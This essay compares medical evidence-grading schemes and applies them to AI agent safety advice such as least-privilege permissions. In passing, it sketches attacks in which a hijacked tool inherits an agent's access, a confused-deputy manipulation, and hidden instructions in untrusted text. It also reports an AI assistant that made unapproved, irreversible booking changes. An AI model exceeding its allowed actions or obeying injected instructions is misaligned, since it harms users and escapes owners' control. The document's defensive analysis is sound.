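# Grading the strength of evidence behind AI agent safety recommendations

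## What a grade of evidence says about a recommendation

Evidence grading rates how well research supports a piece of advice. Medicine has done this formally since 1979, but guidance on AI agents rarely does. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, such as sending email or approving payments. A typical recommendation is that an agent should have no more access than its task needs, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), published in May 2026 by six cyber security agencies from five countries, advises developers to "limit agent permissions to the minimum scope required for approved tasks". The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice in July.

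Limiting an agent's access sounds obviously right, which makes it a good recommendation to question. The six agencies argue that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce, and they illustrate this with an invented company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and starts changing contracts and approving payments without setting off an alarm. The example is believable, but it doesn't show how often this happens, how many such attacks tighter permissions would stop, or how much useful work the agent would fail to do with less access.

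### Certainty and strength

For grading purposes, a recommendation is a statement that a named party should take a named measure in named circumstances. The agencies' sentence nearly fits this definition, since the party is the developer, the measure is a limit on permissions, and the circumstances are any approved task. It involves several claims about what tight permissions do. They might reduce theft by outsiders who hijack the agent, they might reduce damage from the agent's own mistakes, and they will surely make some tasks fail. Each claim concerns a different outcome and has its own body of evidence, meaning all the studies and other findings that bear on it.

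Certainty of evidence is how confident one can be that an estimated effect is close to the true one, or lies on the stated side of a threshold. GRADE, the most widely used medical scheme, rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to pooled trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, which give an estimate of 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. The whole range supports the claim that the drugs prevent some deaths, and also the claim that they prevent at least 5 per 1,000. Certainty is lower for the claim that they prevent at least 10 per 1,000, because part of the range falls below 10. Since the same trials can earn different ratings for different claims, a grader has to write down the claim before rating the evidence. Similarly, it is much easier to be sure that limiting an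 AI agent's permissions prevents some harm than that it halves the losses.

Strength of recommendation is how firmly a panel advises a measure after weighing the certainty of the evidence along with benefits, harms, costs and values. GRADE has two strengths, strong and conditional (called "weak" in older papers). According to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, a strong recommendation means that all or almost all fully informed people would choose the recommended option. A conditional one means that most would, but a minority, usually with different values, would not.

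A recommendation can be weak even when the evidence behind it is high in certainty. *GRADE* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a patient who has had a first blood clot in a deep vein, with no obvious cause, and after some months of treatment must decide whether to stay on the blood thinner warfarin. High-quality trials show that staying on it prevents further clots but causes more bleeding and a good deal of inconvenience. Patients differ in whether they fear another clot or the bleeding more, so the recommendation should be weak despite the quality of the evidence. More trials of the same sort wouldn't change that, because the patients' disagreement isn't about the facts.

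The same paper also gives the opposite case, in which low-quality evidence supports a strong recommendation. Observational studies link aspirin use in children with chickenpox to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness of the brain and liver. Paracetamol relieves pain and fever about as well, so a family loses almost nothing by switching, and a strong recommendation for paracetamol is reasonable.

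If nobody will miss the access that a task doesn't need, the advice on agent access resembles the paracetamol case, and thin evidence of danger could justify firm advice. The advice is closer to the warfarin case if developers can't tell in advance what a task needs, because trimming permissions will then break useful work. Studies of attacks can't settle which case applies, because that depends on the drawbacks of restricting access. The agencies evidently think there are some, since their invented company granted the broad access "to reduce friction". GRADE also treats the paracetamol pattern as an exception. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty, except in special circumstances.

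### Kinds of evidence, in medicine and for agents

Graders first ask how the researchers reached their findings. A flow chart in *Systems to Rate the Strength Of Scientific Evidence* (West, King and colleagues, 2002), a review for the US government, sorts studies partly by whether the investigators assigned the treatment and whether they did so at random. If they did both, the study is a randomised trial. Apart from chance differences, random assignment produces groups that differ only in the treatment, so a later difference in health probably comes from the treatment.

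The closest equivalent for agents is a controlled comparison on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers would run an agent through the tasks once with broad permissions and once with narrow ones, and count the harmful actions and finished tasks each time. This has one advantage over medical research, because the same agent can start from an identical state in both conditions, which is impossible for a patient. But benchmark tasks only approximate real work, and the six agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

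In an observational study, people get a treatment or not for their own reasons, and investigators watch what happens to them. Hormone therapy after the menopause is the usual example of how such studies can mislead. Guyatt and colleagues recount that for a decade organisations told clinicians to encourage it, because observational studies had led them to believe it protected women's hearts. Randomised trials then found no reduction in cardiovascular risk and possibly an increase. West and colleagues, looking at women who already had heart disease, noted that the observational studies mostly agreed with one another and the trials agreed with one another, but the two groups conflicted. Agreement among studies is not very reassuring if they share a flaw, and the likely flaw in the observational studies is that women who took the therapy differed from those who didn't.

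Deployment data, the records of agents doing real work, have the same weakness. Suppose firms with tight permissions report fewer incidents. The six agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A firm that follows the guidance will have both tight permissions and low-risk tasks, so either could explain its low incident count.

An incident report is the counterpart of a medical case report, which describes what happened to one patient without a comparison group. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) passed on an ABC News story about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. Such a report is useful because it establishes that something can happen, but it doesn't show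 how often. It also leaves open whether narrower permissions would have helped, since an assistant that books classes needs some power to change bookings.

Expert opinion is harder to place. In grading, it means an expert's conclusion about what to do, as distinct from the observations the expert can report. Guyatt and colleagues object to listing it as a category of evidence because interpreting any evidence, even good evidence, takes judgment. They would count experts' reports of their own clinical experience as very low-quality evidence, alongside case reports. The counterpart for AI agents is a survey of specialists. If 90 per cent of security engineers endorsed least privilege, a grader would learn what engineers believe but would still have to ask what observations led them to believe it.

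That leaves mechanistic reasoning, an inference from how a system works to what a measure will do. For agents this means an engineering argument, and the agencies base their case for limited access mainly on one. The first step in that argument is very strong. If the operating system blocks an agent from opening the payroll file, no instruction from an attacker can make the agent open it. The later steps are weaker. A user with few privileges may still manipulate a more privileged agent into acting on their behalf, which the agencies call the "confused deputy" pattern. Staff may also tire of failed tasks and restore the agent's access.

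A medical treatment can have its intended first effect without producing the benefit expected to follow. The US Food and Drug Administration licensed two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed irregular heartbeats associated with sudden death. The drugs did suppress these heartbeats, but a randomised trial later found that they increased the risk of sudden death. Guyatt and colleagues think that proper attention to the weakness of the evidence would have saved thousands of lives.

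### How medical grading arose

The Scottish doctor Archie Cochrane complained in a 1972 book that many accepted practices had no randomised trials behind them, as *How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article* recounts. In 1979, the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination made one of the first attempts to address such doubts with explicit grades. *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations* (Atkins, Eccles and colleagues, 2004) describes its method. The task force rated randomised trials as good evidence (level I), observational studies with a comparison group as fair (level II), and expert opinion as poor (level III). The level of evidence directly determined the strength of the recommendation, so good evidence led to a strong recommendation (grade A).

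Anyone could learn this rule in a minute, but as Atkins and colleagues point out, graders had to make many unstated judgments, such as whether a small, badly designed trial still belonged in level I or what to do when trials contradicted each other. The rule also did not explicitly account for trade-offs, so long-term warfarin would presumably have received an A.

Many other organisations wrote their own schemes. When the US Congress asked in 1999 for methods of rating scientific evidence, West and colleagues found 121 systems. Forty of these rated whole bodies of evidence (most of the rest rated single studies), and only seven fully covered the quality, quantity and consistency of the studies. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* reports that a Canadian review in 2005 found nearly 50 evidence grading systems in earlier reviews and another 10 through experts. One organisation could grade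 a recommendation "II-2, B" while another graded the same recommendation "C+, 1".

West and colleagues cite an experiment by Juni and colleagues, who applied 25 quality scales to the same 17 trials of drugs to prevent blood clots after surgery. Trials rated high quality on one scale were rated low quality on another. When only the high-quality trials were pooled, the estimated effect of the drugs depended on which scale was used to select the trials.

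According to *What is GRADE?*, the GRADE Working Group began in 2000 as an informal collaboration of people who wanted to fix this. In an early project, twelve assessors scored six prominent schemes against twelve criteria, and their scores agreed poorly. Most of the assessors had helped to develop one of the six, which Atkins and colleagues concede may have biased them. They did agree that none of the schemes covered everything important, and that a panel should present its judgment of the evidence separately from its judgment of the balance between benefits and harms.

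By the GRADE Working Group's count, more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use GRADE. The 2008 paper discloses that GRADE's success helps its authors' academic careers, which is relevant when reading its list of GRADE's advantages. The earlier confusion over grading systems has shrunk but not disappeared. In *Quality appraisal of clinical practice guidelines addressing massage interventions*, 34 guidelines used ten types of grading system, with 16 using GRADE.

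### Few studies of systems that keep changing

Medical grading developed around treatments that don't change over time, such as warfarin, and that have often been studied by many people. Someone grading advice about AI agents usually has far less evidence. For example, there may be only one benchmark comparison, or none, that tests whether limiting access reduces harm for a particular type of agent doing a particular type of work.

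Agents also change within months. The six agencies describe an agent as a model plus tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows, and a developer can replace any of these at any time. Scarce studies and rapid change make each other worse. Ten small trials of warfarin can be pooled because they all tested the same drug, but ten benchmark comparisons spread over two years may have tested ten different agents, and a grader who pools them has to argue that the differences don't matter.

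This makes the medical definitions somewhat hard to apply. In 2008 Guyatt and colleagues defined evidence as high-quality if further research was very unlikely to change confidence in the estimated effect. Hardly any measurement of how agents behave could meet that standard, because further research will study newer agents. The later definition, which concerns whether the true effect lies on one side of a threshold, is easier to apply, provided that the grader states which agents the claim covers and as of what date. Engineering arguments about permissions probably stay valid longer than measurements of behaviour, because permission checks sit outside the model and don't change when the model does. However, a more capable agent may find a way around them that an older one missed.

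## Choosing among the medical grading schemes

After writing down a claim about an agent and gathering the relevant studies, a grader needs a set of rules for turning those studies into a rating. The same small trial and couple of observational studies can receive an A, a B, a "low" or no grade, depending on the scheme the panel picked.

### The question and its outcomes

GRADE begins with an explicit question and a list of all the important outcomes (*GRADE guidelines 1*). The question names a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome (PICO). For agent permissions, the population might be agents that handle refunds for online shops. The intervention would be access to refund functions only, the comparison would be access to the whole customer database, and one outcome would be the money lost to fraud in a year. In *Core GRADE 1*, Guyatt (2025) also has users consider at this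 stage whether effects might differ between groups of patients. The paper is the first in a seven-part BMJ series that reduces GRADE to what a panel needs to compare two options. The GRADE Working Group hasn't formally endorsed the series, although Guyatt was one of GRADE's main developers.

The panel sorts outcomes into critical, important and unimportant, and rates the evidence for each outcome separately. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with nine studies of compression stockings on long flights. Certainty is high that the stockings prevent symptomless clots in deep veins (about 1 per 1,000 low-risk travellers with stockings, compared with 10 without them). It is moderate for clots in surface veins, because the plausible range includes a small increase. It is low for swelling,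 because the researchers used an unvalidated scale and didn't blind the measurement. None of the 2,821 participants died or developed a clot that caused symptoms, so the studies give no estimate for the most serious outcomes. Tests of AI agents could easily provide good evidence about minor failures and none about rare disasters in the same way.

### The starting level

A body of randomised trials starts at high and a body of observational studies at low, because people who get a treatment outside a trial may differ from those who don't. ROBINS-I, a questionnaire for judging non-randomised studies, already asks whether such differences could explain the result, so a reviewer who started a study at low and then marked it down on ROBINS-I for the same flaw would penalise it twice. In the eighteenth paper of the *GRADE Guidelines* series, Schünemann and colleagues therefore advise that every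 study may start at high when reviewers use ROBINS-I, but that reviewers should generally take off two levels for the lack of randomisation. This usually brings observational evidence back to low, as there are very few examples in which a smaller deduction was appropriate.

Reviews differ on whether evidence from outside randomised trials starts at high or low certainty. *Effectiveness of outpatient financing reform from health savings accounts to pooling scheme*, a review of Chinese health insurance, started non-randomised studies at high. *Association Between Arterial Hypertension and Periodontitis* started observational studies at low. *Assessing certainty of evidence*, from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, starts both randomised and non-randomised trials at high, and only observational studies at low. A reader who sees "started at high" therefore can't conclude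 much without also seeing the deductions.

Core GRADE still starts non-randomized studies at low certainty and leaves ROBINS-I to users who want to go further. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that review teams often used the first version of ROBINS-I incorrectly and misunderstood its questions. It suggests the simpler Newcastle-Ottawa scale instead, but that choice is debatable. In *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*, Kolaski, Logan and Ioannidis (2023) complain that many reviewers justify using this scale by citing a publication that calls it unreliable and recommends against it.

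Studies without a comparison group are nearly always rated very low certainty, but Guyatt and colleagues make an exception for harms that only the treatment can cause. In a database of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, 1.64 per 1,000 were hospitalized with intestinal bleeding within 30 days and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforation. These complications hardly ever happen to people who haven't had the procedure, so the study gives high-certainty evidence without a control group. Unapproved payments by an AI agent might qualify for the same reason. A good count would establish how often agents make them, but not whether a particular safeguard prevents them.

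### Five reasons to rate down

The five kinds of problem are risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. A serious problem lowers the rating by one level, and a very serious one lowers it by two.

Risk of bias is the chance that a study's design or conduct pushed its result away from the truth. Core GRADE uses a flow chart to assess it. Reviewers label each study high or low risk, then check how much weight the high-risk studies carry in the pooled estimate. If the high-risk studies dominate (the suggested cut-offs are 55 and 65 per cent), reviewers usually lower the certainty rating by one level. Otherwise, they compare the results of the high-risk and low-risk studies. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the low-risk trials found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1 day, while the high-risk trials found a reduction of 4.4 days. The reviewers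 used only the low-risk trials and didn't lower the rating. If the two groups had agreed, the reviewers would have kept all the trials, because agreement would suggest that the flaws had done little damage.

The grading looks more precise than the judgment it depends on. Guyatt and colleagues cite three reviews that called a study high-risk if it had one, two or three flawed items, respectively. They prefer a threshold of one or two, but concede that nobody knows how often a risk of bias produces actual bias.

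Inconsistency means unexplained differences between the results of studies. If reviewers can explain the differences, they split the evidence. For example, surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery helps patients who have symptoms and severe narrowing but appears to harm those with neither, so Schünemann and colleagues would give each group its own table. Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 3*, keeps a single summary when reviewers find no credible subgroup effect, and rates it down if necessary. On a question-and-answer page, Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, he says reviewers should propose such an effect only if they have a compelling biological reason to expect it and can state its direction in advance. The need for a biological reason is one place where mechanistic reasoning enters GRADE. The test would also stop a grader from deciding, after seeing two conflicting studies of AI agents, that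 the choice of model must explain the conflict.

Indirectness is a difference between what researchers studied and what the recommendation is about. The patients may differ, or the study may have taken place in specialist hospitals with unusually skilled staff. The researchers may also have measured a surrogate outcome, which stands in for the outcome that matters. A study of AI agents, for example, might measure blocked actions instead of prevented harm.

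Imprecision is uncertainty that comes from too few observations. Core GRADE compares the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range within which the true effect plausibly lies, with a threshold, which is either no effect or the smallest effect that patients would consider important. An interval that crosses the chosen threshold lowers the rating by at least one level, and usually by two if it includes both an important benefit and an important harm. Guyatt and colleagues dropped further thresholds for moderate and large effects because users found them difficult. The official *GRADE Guidance* (2025) still offers decision thresholds for judging how large benefits and harms are. Judging imprecision requires absolute numbers in either version, because halving a risk could mean going from 2 per cent to 1 or from 40 to 20.

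Even an interval that clears the threshold can mislead if the trial was small and the effect looks large. Under Core GRADE, reviewers then compare the trial's size with the optimal information size, which is the number of participants a properly planned trial would enroll to detect a modest effect. A reviewer asked Clarity Research about a single trial with only a handful of events, which seemed to get too high a rating because its interval excluded the possibility of no effect. Guyatt replied that the evidence was clearly low in certainty and quite possibly very low. A trial that falls far enough short of the optimal size can lose two or even three levels for imprecision.

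Publication bias arises when researchers or sponsors withhold unwelcome results. Guyatt and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Statistical tests for missing studies need at least ten studies, so when there are fewer, Core GRADE relies on the rougher test of whether all the studies are small and most are industry-funded. A vendor's small tests of its own agent safeguards deserve the same suspicion.

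### Three reasons to rate up, or two

Reviewers can also raise a rating, mostly for observational studies. One reason is a large effect, which differences between the groups can't easily explain. If a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, reviewers consider adding one level, and if it multiplies or divides the risk by five, they consider adding two. In observational studies, infants who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death of those who slept on their backs, which would justify adding one level. Core GRADE allows the increase only if the studies haven't already lost a level for their own flaws.

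Another reason is a dose-response gradient, in which more of the treatment is associated with more of the effect. But something other than the treatment can cause this pattern. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but smoking caused the cancer, and heavy smokers drank more coffee.

Standard GRADE has one more reason to rate evidence up, which applies when every plausible bias would have worked against the observed effect. Suppose companies gave narrow permissions mainly to the agents that did their riskiest work, and those agents still caused fewer incidents than other agents. The difference in risk would have hidden some of the benefit, so the true effect is probably larger than the observed one. Core GRADE doesn't include this as a reason to rate up, though the direction of a bias can still be a reason not to rate down. The omission matters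 for deployment data on AI agents, where this pattern could well occur.

The omission also creates a small formal problem. The GRADE Working Group asks anyone who claims to have used GRADE to consider all eight reasons explicitly, including the one that Core GRADE omits. Taken literally, this means a panel following only the BMJ series can't claim to have used GRADE.

### The overall rating

A recommendation usually involves several outcomes, so the panel also needs an overall rating of the evidence. The usual GRADE rule is to take the lowest rating among the critical outcomes. For example, the evidence might give high certainty that narrow permissions reduce theft but very low certainty about how much useful work they prevent. The overall rating is then very low if the panel classes lost work as critical, and high if it classes lost work as important but not critical. A panel that decides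 which outcomes are critical after seeing their ratings can therefore largely choose the overall rating.

Core GRADE ends with a check on whether the final rating looks right. Guyatt, answering questions for Clarity Research, calls it a fundamental principle that ratings should reflect the raters' thoughtful overall impressions. In one answer, he would take two levels off for imprecision if the evidence had no other problems, but might take off only one if it had already lost a level for another reason, so that it ends at low instead of very low. That seems reasonable for someone who has spent decades watching which medical findings hold up. Nobody has comparable experience with AI agents, so a panel grading evidence about them would be correcting explicit rules with untrained intuition.

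### The main alternatives

The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's 2009 table ranks evidence by study design. For treatments it has ten steps, from 1a (a systematic review of randomised trials with similar results) down to 5. Consistent level 1 studies get a letter grade of A, level 2 or 3 studies a B, level 4 studies a C, and level 5 evidence a D. Graders can add a minus sign when a single result has a wide confidence interval or when the studies in a review conflict, which limits the grade to D. In 2011 the Centre replaced this table with one that has five levels and no letter grades. A single randomised trial is now level 2, and graders may move evidence down for reasons much like GRADE's or up for a large effect. The Centre describes the 2011 table as a shortcut to the likely best evidence and warns that it doesn't provide recommendations.

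The Scottish Intercollegiate Guidelines Network (SIGN) rated evidence by both study design and quality. Its levels run from 1++, for trials and reviews with a very low risk of bias, through cohort and case-control studies at level 2 and case reports at level 3, to expert opinion at level 4. SIGN then assigned a letter from A to D that also reflected how consistent the evidence was and whether it applied directly to the patients. It marked some advice as a "good practice point", based on the guideline group's clinical experience. Kolaski and colleagues list SIGN among the bodies that now endorse GRADE, so the letters matter mainly for reading older guidelines. They also object that labels such as "cohort study" are ambiguous, that even trained methodologists disagree about them, and that they hide the features that make a particular study prone to bias. This objection applies to any ranking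 by study design.

The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other prevention, estimates the net benefit of a service (benefits minus harms) and rates its certainty about that estimate as high, moderate or low. It then uses a grid to combine the two into a letter grade. A service gets an A if the Task Force has high certainty that the net benefit is substantial, and a D if it has at least moderate certainty that there is no net benefit. Low certainty always results in an I, for "insufficient evidence", which isn't a recommendation for or against the service.

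The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association give each recommendation a class and a level, which can occur in any combination. The class indicates how firmly to act, from 1 (strong) through 2a and 2b to 3 (no benefit, or harm). The level describes the evidence, from A (high-quality evidence from more than one randomised trial) through B-R (randomised) and B-NR (non-randomised) to C-LD (limited data) and C-EO (expert opinion).

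SORT, the Strength of Recommendation Taxonomy, comes from the editors of American family medicine journals and is the simplest of these schemes. A recommendation gets an A if it is based on consistent, good-quality evidence about outcomes that patients care about, such as survival or symptoms, and a B if that evidence is inconsistent or of limited quality. All other recommendations get a C, including those based on trials that measured only a laboratory value.

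| Scheme | Object of the grade | Levels | Certainty separate from strength? | Expert opinion | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE | Evidence for each outcome, then the recommendation | 4 for certainty, 2 for strength | Yes | Not a category of evidence | No level of its own; helps in judging subgroups and indirectness |
| Oxford 2009 | Studies and reviews, then the recommendation | 10 for treatments, 4 letters | No, the letter follows the level | Level 5, grade D | Level 5, grade D |
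| Oxford 2011 | Evidence for a question | 5 | Gives no strength | Not listed | Level 5 |
| SIGN (older form) | Studies, then the recommendation | 8, then 4 letters | No, the letter reflects the evidence | Level 4, grade D, or a good practice point | Not listed |
| US Preventive Services Task Force | Net benefit of a service | 3 for certainty, 5 letters | Rated separately, then merged in the letter | No substitute for missing studies | Supporting consideration |
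| American heart associations | Recommendation and evidence | 5 classes, 5 levels | Yes | C-EO | C-LD, if studied in humans |
| SORT | Studies, then the recommendation | 3, then 3 letters | No | C | C |

### One small body of evidence, several grades

Suppose a company supplies office agents to 800 customers. It randomly gives half of them an agent with narrow permissions and half an agent with broad ones. Over six months, reviewers who don't know which group a customer is in find at least one harmful action at 12 customers in the narrow group and 24 in the broad group. The relative risk is 0.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.99. Two observational studies of firms that chose their own permissions find 30 and 40 per cent fewer incidents with narrow ones. The mechanism is plausible, since an agent can't misuse access it doesn't have. Nobody has measured how much useful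 work the narrow permissions prevented.

Under GRADE, the trial starts at high certainty. Its confidence interval only just excludes no effect, and a halving counts as a large effect, so its sample size has to be checked against the optimal information size. To detect a fall from 6 per cent to 4.5 per cent with the usual error rates, a trial would need about 6,900 customers, and this one had less than an eighth of that. The top of the interval is also nearly four times the bottom, and Core GRADE suggests considering a two-level drop once that ratio reaches three. The trial therefore ends at low certainty. The observational studies start at low, and their effects of 30 and 40 per cent are too small to raise them. The mechanism doesn't raise the rating either. The certainty that narrow permissions reduce harmful actions is therefore low, and if the panel regards lost work as a critical outcome,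 the overall rating is very low.

Following the flow chart mechanically can produce inconsistent ratings. The more ambitious claim is that narrow permissions spare at least 10 customers per 1,000. The estimate is 30 per 1,000, with a range from 1 to 45, so the interval crosses the threshold. The chart then requires a one-level drop and makes a second level optional. Someone could therefore rate the ambitious claim moderate and the modest claim low, which makes no sense because sparing ten customers entails sparing some. Guyatt's final step back would catch the mistake.

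Under Oxford's 2009 table, the recommendation's grade depends on whether the grader considers the trial's interval "wide". If not, the trial is level 1b and the recommendation gets an A. If so, the trial gets a minus sign and supports only a D, even though the two observational studies alone would have supported a B. The 2011 table produces a smaller difference, placing the trial at level 2, or at level 3 after a deduction for imprecision.

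SORT gives a B because the trial is too small to count as good quality. The Preventive Services Task Force would probably issue an I statement, because it grades net benefit and half of that calculation is missing. Under the heart associations' scheme, the evidence is B-R (moderate-quality, randomised), and the panel could assign class 1, 2a or 2b depending on how it weighed the risk of lost work.

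Two of the disagreements have identifiable causes. GRADE and the 2009 Oxford table disagree because GRADE penalises small trials by degrees, while Oxford either ignores their size or penalises it severely. The Task Force and SORT disagree about how to treat missing information about harms. Others are barely disagreements, because the labels describe different things, as when the B in SORT grades a recommendation and the B in B-R grades evidence.

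### An appraisal from 2004

Atkins and colleagues appraised six schemes, those of Oxford, SIGN, the US Preventive Services Task Force, the American College of Chest Physicians, Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council and a US task force on community prevention. The twelve assessors considered only one suitable for questions of effectiveness, harm, diagnosis and prognosis alike. They thought none was usable by all of professionals, patients and policy makers, and they rated all six poorly for reproducibility. They also found minor variations on these schemes among the systems used by 51 organisations that sponsor guidelines.

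The assessors had ties to the schemes, and their opinions are also old. The Task Force revised its grade definitions in 2007, and Oxford replaced its table in 2011. The six schemes assessed didn't include SORT or the heart associations' scheme. The appraisal explains why the working group built something new, but it can't show that GRADE is better than the schemes in use today.

### When the evidence is thin

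Most claims about AI agent safeguards will rest on a few studies at most, and nearly all of them will rate low or very low under GRADE. Those ratings are probably accurate but not very informative, because "very low" can cover a flawed field study, two incident reports or an expert's recollections. However, GRADE also provides a written reason for each level lost, and researchers can use a reason such as "low, because one trial had 36 events" to decide what to do next. Guyatt also argues, in his answers for Clarity Research, that even a single small study needs a rating, because people considering a treatment should know the best estimate and how far to trust it. Developers considering a safeguard need the same information.

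The heart associations' scheme makes finer distinctions among the weakest grades of evidence, where most agent evidence falls. It separates limited data from expert opinion (C-EO), so a reader can see at once when a firm recommendation rests on opinion. Its weakness is that the labels don't discourage a panel from repeatedly pairing class 1 with C-EO.

SORT is quick to use, and its main distinction applies well to agents. A study that counts blocked actions would get a C, however large and careful it was, until someone showed that blocking them prevented harm. The Task Force's scheme is the best at making a panel consider a safeguard's downsides, but a panel that used it for agents would issue almost only I statements, and developers have to set permissions today. SIGN's good practice points suit advice that nobody would bother to test, such as keeping a record of which agents a company is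 running. Oxford's 2011 table is useful for deciding what evidence to look for first. The 2009 version is a poor choice for small studies because the grade depends heavily on what counts as "wide".

GRADE is the best base for a panel starting now, mainly because it rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation and requires graders to explain their judgments. Its lowest levels are coarse, but the panel can compensate by noting the kind of evidence behind each rating, as the heart associations do. Such a note keeps the ratings comparable with those of other panels. The panel should not add a fifth level or a bonus for good engineering arguments. The GRADE Working Group discourages "modified GRADE approaches" because they would bring back the confusion of the years before 2000.

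## Schemes already used for evidence about AI systems

The main guidance on AI agents doesn't grade its evidence the way GRADE would require. The six agencies led by the Australian Signals Directorate give no certainty rating for any of their recommendations. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, gives none for the 35 controls in its *Baseline Controls*. A few researchers have built schemes for grading evidence about AI systems, but mostly to judge a single product or company.

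### How agent guidance describes its support

The six agencies use words that sound like grades but never define them. They "strongly recommend" that organisations fit agent risks into their existing security model, then "further recommend" never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access. Someone used to GRADE would read the advice on access as weaker. The agencies surely don't mean that, since elsewhere they call strict adherence to least privilege critical.

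They also come close to giving all their evidence a single rating. They write that current methods for testing agent security can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real use, "making reliable validation of agent security and system architectures nearly impossible". That is a good reason for low certainty, but they don't apply it to their own list, which includes both ordinary limits on access and reputation scores for agents without indicating which has better support.

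GovTech's list has columns for the component, the risk and the control. A column for evidence would be easy to add, and the ratings would probably differ a lot between rows. One row advises developers to apply least privilege, and another advises them to put tags around the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) so that the model can tell it apart from a user's request. The tags work only if the model treats the tagged text differently. In *AgentStripes*, a scheme for rating released agents, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) plan to give similar marking of untrusted text at most 1 point out of 3, because a model can still follow instructions inside the marked text.

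The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), presents "emerging best practices". Its table of sample controls has no ratings, but IMDA ranks some kinds of safeguard. For riskier actions, it prefers blocking a tool at the system level to telling the agent not to use it, and it explains why.

IMDA also includes case studies from companies. In one, Cyber Sierra describes an agent that cut the time needed to fill in security questionnaires from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. The company added several checks to stop the agent from inventing answers, but the case study doesn't report error rates with and without them. It is a useful description of what one firm built, but very weak evidence that the checks work.

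Other bodies cite the number of people who took part. OWASP (2025), an open-source security community, says that more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers contributed to its list of the top ten risks for agentic applications, which it calls "globally peer-reviewed". *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports wide agreement among commenters that agents pose new security threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Both documents report expert opinion without the observations behind it.

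Agreement between the documents adds less evidence than it seems to, because they refer to one another and to shared sources, and they can all recommend a measure that nobody has tested. Least privilege appears in the six agencies' guidance, both Singaporean documents and AgentStripes, but these should not be counted as four separate endorsements. The six agencies send readers to OWASP for an up-to-date list of threats, Naik and colleagues drew some of their capabilities from OWASP's agentic guidance, and IMDA refers readers to GovTech for more controls.

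### AgentStripes, for one released agent

AgentStripes, published in October 2026 by a team at the Indian company Algen.AI, places one released version of an agent on a scale from 0 to 7 stripes. Language models acting as judges check 40 capabilities, such as whether a run has to stop eventually and whether actions with real-world effects wait for a person's approval. Each capability gets a rating of 0 (absent), 1 (basic), 2 (adequate) or 3 (strong). A separate evidence level records the basis for each rating.

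| Evidence level | Source of the evidence | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Assessors could not check | 0 |
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 (0.90 for three capabilities that no run could show) |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 |
| E4 | A published test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| E5a | The assessor's own sandbox | 1.00 |
| E5b | Testing independent of both assessor and developer | 1.00 |

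This separation is the scheme's best feature. An excellent approval step that exists only in the manual gets a 3 at E1, so a reader can see both that the step is excellent and that it exists only on paper. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, is a precedent. Its levels, EAL1 to EAL7, describe how rigorously evaluators checked a product, regardless of which security functions its maker claims.

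Naik and colleagues then partly undo the separation by multiplying the two numbers. A capability's score is its rating divided by 3, times its evidence credit. A strong approval step found only in the documentation scores 1 × 0.50 = 0.50, which is higher than the 0.67 × 0.70 = 0.47 for an adequate one found in the code. Because of cases like this, they report the two profiles separately. They set the credits by their own judgment, without outside experts, and haven't calibrated them.

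The capabilities are weighted by severity and combined into a score out of 100, with one stripe for every 12.5 points. Whatever its score, an agent that is less than adequate on any applicable safety capability in a core set of six gets at most one stripe. To get more than two, an agent must show the main safety behaviours in actual runs. For resisting instructions hidden in outside content, this means passing at least 20 attack cases that the developer hasn't seen, five times each, without a failure. Even if those cases were a random sample of attacks, 20 clean results would be compatible with failure on up to about 14 per cent of attacks. The evidence levels don't reflect this uncertainty, because a test with 20 cases gets the same credit as one with 20,000.

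Least privilege is classed as highly important but also as an "emerging" practice, and emerging practices count only when they raise the score. An agent with unlimited access therefore loses no points for that access. The next version of the method will count least privilege normally.

The team tried the scheme on 30 public agent repositories. They used only the repositories' code and documentation, so none could get more than two stripes. Seventeen got one stripe, one got two, and the other 12 remained undecided because the judges hadn't seen the necessary files. Levels often changed when the judges saw different material, and the team revised its rules after seeing the first results. The team warns against using a level to accept an agent for deployment or to predict incidents, because no evidence yet supports either use.

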